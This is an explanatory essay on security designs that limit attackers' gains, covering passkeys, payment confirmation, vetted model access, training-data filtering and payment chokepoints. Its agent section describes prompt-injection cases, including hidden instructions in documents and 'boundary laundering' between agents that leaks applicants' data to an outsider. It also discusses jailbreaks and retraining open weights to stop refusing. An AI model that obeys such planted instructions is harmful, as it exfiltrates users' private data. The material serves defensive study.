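Nobody can define an honest email or a harmless request precisely enough to check it as exactly as a key. But a defender can sometimes ensure that an attacker gains little from a message that passes every filter.

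### Passkeys and fake websites

A password is a secret that people can type into the wrong website. One-time codes have the same weakness, because a fake page can ask for the code and the attacker can enter it on the real site seconds later. A passkey avoids it, because a phone, computer or password manager holds the passkey for one particular site. A security key is a small physical device that does the same job. Logging in works like this:

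1. During setup, the device creates two linked keys for the website. It sends the site the public key, keeps the private key, and records the site's address.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks the address of the page and allows only a passkey for that address. Once the user approves, the device signs the random number and the address with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

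Suppose a phishing email leads to a perfect copy of a bank's login page at a different address. The device has no passkey for that address, so the victim has nothing to hand over. The attacker can forward the random number that the bank wants signed, but the browser won't let the device sign it for the wrong site. No version of the email can obtain a valid signature this way, however many the attacker tries, as long as the browser and device work properly.

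The best-known early evidence for security keys comes from Google, which told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. That record had no comparison group. In a year-long study published in 2019, Google found that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. If each targeted attempt had an independent 24% chance of beating the text-message code, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

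A better-written phishing email doesn't weaken the passkey check, because the check doesn't depend on the email. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* (2026) acknowledges that AI can make phishing more effective but says the core defences still apply.

Attackers have instead turned to the steps around the login. In device-code phishing, they abuse a sign-in method meant for televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard. The attacker starts a login, gets a code, and persuades the victim to enter it on the genuine website. The victim's passkey works correctly, but the victim has approved the attacker's device. Microsoft reported in February 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2372 had been doing this since August 2024. Companies can block this kind of login for employees who don't need it.

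Attackers can also get around a passkey by stealing the session. After a login, the site gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every page. Malware on the victim's computer can copy that token, and the attacker may then not need to log in. Tying the token to one device makes the copy useless elsewhere. Attackers can also claim that the passkey has failed and ask for a password and code, which works if the account still accepts them. A passkey therefore protects an account only as well as the account's weakest alternative login or recovery method, and retries become useful again wherever the attacker can use persuasion.

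### Confirming payments through a second channel

Passkeys don't prevent fraud in which the right person logs in to the right bank and pays the wrong account. A company can reduce this risk by phoning a supplier before acting on an email that asks to change the supplier's bank details. The employee has to call a number already on file, because any number in the email could belong to the attacker.

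Suppose a fraudulent email convinces 10% of employees, and the telephone check misses 1% of the frauds that reach it. One email in 1,000 then leads to a payment. If employees call the number in the email, the check may miss nearly all the frauds, which would return the rate to almost 10%. These rates are assumed, but the example shows why the telephone check has to be independent of the email.

Banks can apply the same idea by showing the recipient and amount on the customer's phone before approving a transfer. Since 2019, EU rules have required many online payments to use an approval code tied to both details, so malicious software can't change the recipient afterwards and reuse the code. The customer still has to read the screen and know who should receive the money. A fraudster can also persuade the victim to approve the payment, take over the victim's phone number, or break into the real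 supplier's systems. Imitating a supplier's voice is much less useful when the company calls the supplier on a known number.

### Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

AI agents need a similar separation, since a specialised attacker hijacked most of its test scenarios even against the extra safeguards described earlier. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced one such design, CaMeL, which builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model plans the actions without ever seeing untrusted content, which is read only by a quarantined model that has no tools.

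For example, a user might ask the agent to find meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The privileged model turns the request into a short program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the colleague. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger, the quarantined model may repeat it in the summary, but the program has no step that emails a stranger.

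This separation alone doesn't protect the data the program handles. A malicious document could supply a false email address for a step that legitimately sends an email. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each action, ordinary software checks these labels against a policy and allows or denies the action. A policy can stop the agent from sending private notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them, whatever the document contains.

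*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can follow only a plan based on trusted information. The agent can still be fooled, because untrusted content may determine which branch of the plan it takes, although that content can't add a new branch. Untrusted content can also make a summary false, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to mislead the reader.

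*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks such as "do whatever this email asks", because the agent has to read untrusted text before it can know what to do.

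Someone also has to write policies that match what the user wants. A policy that lets the agent email anyone does little to protect private data, while a very strict one interrupts ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to verify in advance how information will flow.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Text that a user pastes into a request would reach the privileged model directly, so an attacker could try to get the user to paste in a malicious document. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness when several agents work together. They told a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A second agent retrieved the data, a third sent the message, and all three used CaMeL.

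The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so it sent the message to the colleague and the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also show that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, any system of this kind with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data breaks the guarantee, even if each agent satisfies it alone.

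The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would still have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so the drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters more than its size suggests. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

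CaMeL blocked all five trials of a different attack, which needed to hijack a single agent's plan. That result alone is weak evidence, because an attack that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in 20. The stronger reason to expect no successes is that the agent's planner never receives the attacker's text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler design rule. It identifies three properties that together make prompt injection most dangerous:

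- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can limit the assistant to messages from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require approval before it writes to an unfamiliar recipient. Any one of these measures prevents the message from causing the theft.

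The rule restricts some useful combinations of capabilities. A travel agent that reads the web and holds payment details would need a person to confirm each booking. Meta acknowledges that the rule suits background tasks poorly because approval would interrupt them, but it does not report how many tasks are lost. The rule also does not prevent lesser harms, such as false information in a reply, and an agent without private data might still send spam.

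Human approval is also a filter. If a tired user wrongly approved 2% of malicious actions, an attacker who could trigger 100 independent requests would have an 87% chance of getting at least one approved. Asking permission before each email only reduces this risk, whereas removing the agent's ability to send email avoids it.

### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

These designs protect an agent's user from outsiders, but they don't help when the user is the attacker and wants the model's knowledge, as in a jailbreak. A developer can instead offer the full capability only to people it has vetted. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos, the restricted counterpart of Fable. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access.

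Vetted access makes a strict public filter easier to justify, because a security company that Fable blocks can apply for vetted access instead. If a vetted customer misuses the model, the developer can hold that customer responsible and close its account. The filter is still necessary because Fable has the same capability as Mythos, and anyone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards with a jailbreak gets that capability without being vetted.

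Attackers can also target the approved organisations, by stealing an account, recruiting an employee or submitting a false application. Each additional organisation gives them another chance to succeed. If, for illustration, each had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to a small group of organisations. By August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it had put Mythos 5 into its own security product and planned to offer it through partners' tools. Access through a tool can be narrower than access to the model itself, which may limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account.

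### Removing knowledge from training

Vetting works only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, bans and monitoring no longer apply, and the developer can't recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has a reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

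Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had traced the model's growing ability to exploit software flaws to security material in two later stages of training. It removed that material but kept general programming tasks, then tested versions trained with and without the material against recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

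| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. Extra attempts could recover some of the loss. If all tasks were equally difficult and attempts were independent, these three-attempt scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% per attempt before the removal and 43% after it, and the released model would need five attempts to beat the other model's three-attempt score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so catching up would probably take more attempts, and the released model might never solve some tasks. An attacker testing exploits on their own computer can keep retrying.

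Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that an attacker could also choose the DeepSeek model, which scored higher on Moonshot's test. Moonshot says it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do, rather than to make Kimi K3.1 Pro harmless, and by its own measurements it succeeded. It also argues that open models help defenders check old software, and that removing hacking knowledge weakens defenders as well as attackers.

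Removing material from the training data may work better for specialised facts than for a skill such as hacking, which draws on ordinary programming ability. *Deep Ignorance* is the main study of removing dangerous biological material. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the study's 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about biological threats. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, is much weaker because further training can quickly undo it.

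Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing unwanted knowledge while a model was learning everything else. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. To make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text as they would if the model had only been filtered. The suppression also impaired the model's learning of other material, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

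Such a cost deters a lone attacker more than a community of attackers. If suppression raised the cost of retraining a filtered model from $1,000 to $20,000, someone who wanted a single answer might give up. But once one person had paid, they could publish the retrained weights, and each further user would pay almost nothing. The cost per success would fall as more people used the weights, as it does with a reusable jailbreak.

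Filtering can also make a model less useful to honest users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard useful knowledge. It proposes filtering smaller pieces of text instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model without the knowledge may acquire it through online search, so an attacker doesn't always need to retrain the model. Removal therefore protects most when the information is also hard to find elsewhere and the model can't easily work it out from what remains.

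### Cutting off the money

Attackers who want money can succeed at every earlier step and still fail to get paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the weakest point in the business behind spam. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders and traced where the payments went.

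The sellers could easily replace most of what they used, but not their banks. New web addresses cost under a dollar each in bulk, and thousands of companies could host a website. But all 76 purchases for which the researchers received transaction details went through 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Replacing a bank was also slow. A legitimate account took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no intermediary willing to provide one in less than five days. Intermediaries also held back part of the seller's money in case of problems. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after the study and found that many sellers still used the same banks. Most of those that had switched used other banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

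These later orders showed how few banks the sellers used, but didn't test what would happen if those banks closed the sellers' accounts. *Priceless*, a 2012 follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that persistent complaints from brand owners could get accounts closed and seriously disrupt sellers. Another proposal was for card networks to refuse payments to the banks of known spammers. According to Discover, similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling, but the proposal raised concerns about civil liberties. A false positive could also cut off a legitimate business.

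Payment controls are valuable against retries because the attacker has to get around them for every success. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 1% of the time, and collecting the money costs $50. Each success then costs $51. If attempts became 13 times cheaper, the cost would fall only to about $50.08, because better text generation doesn't remove the $50 cost of collecting the money.

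The defence works only if the attacker needs a payment system that has few alternatives and an operator willing to intervene. Fraudsters can switch to cryptocurrency, gift cards or other people's bank accounts, each of which needs its own controls. Someone who wants secret documents or instructions for a weapon doesn't need to collect a payment.
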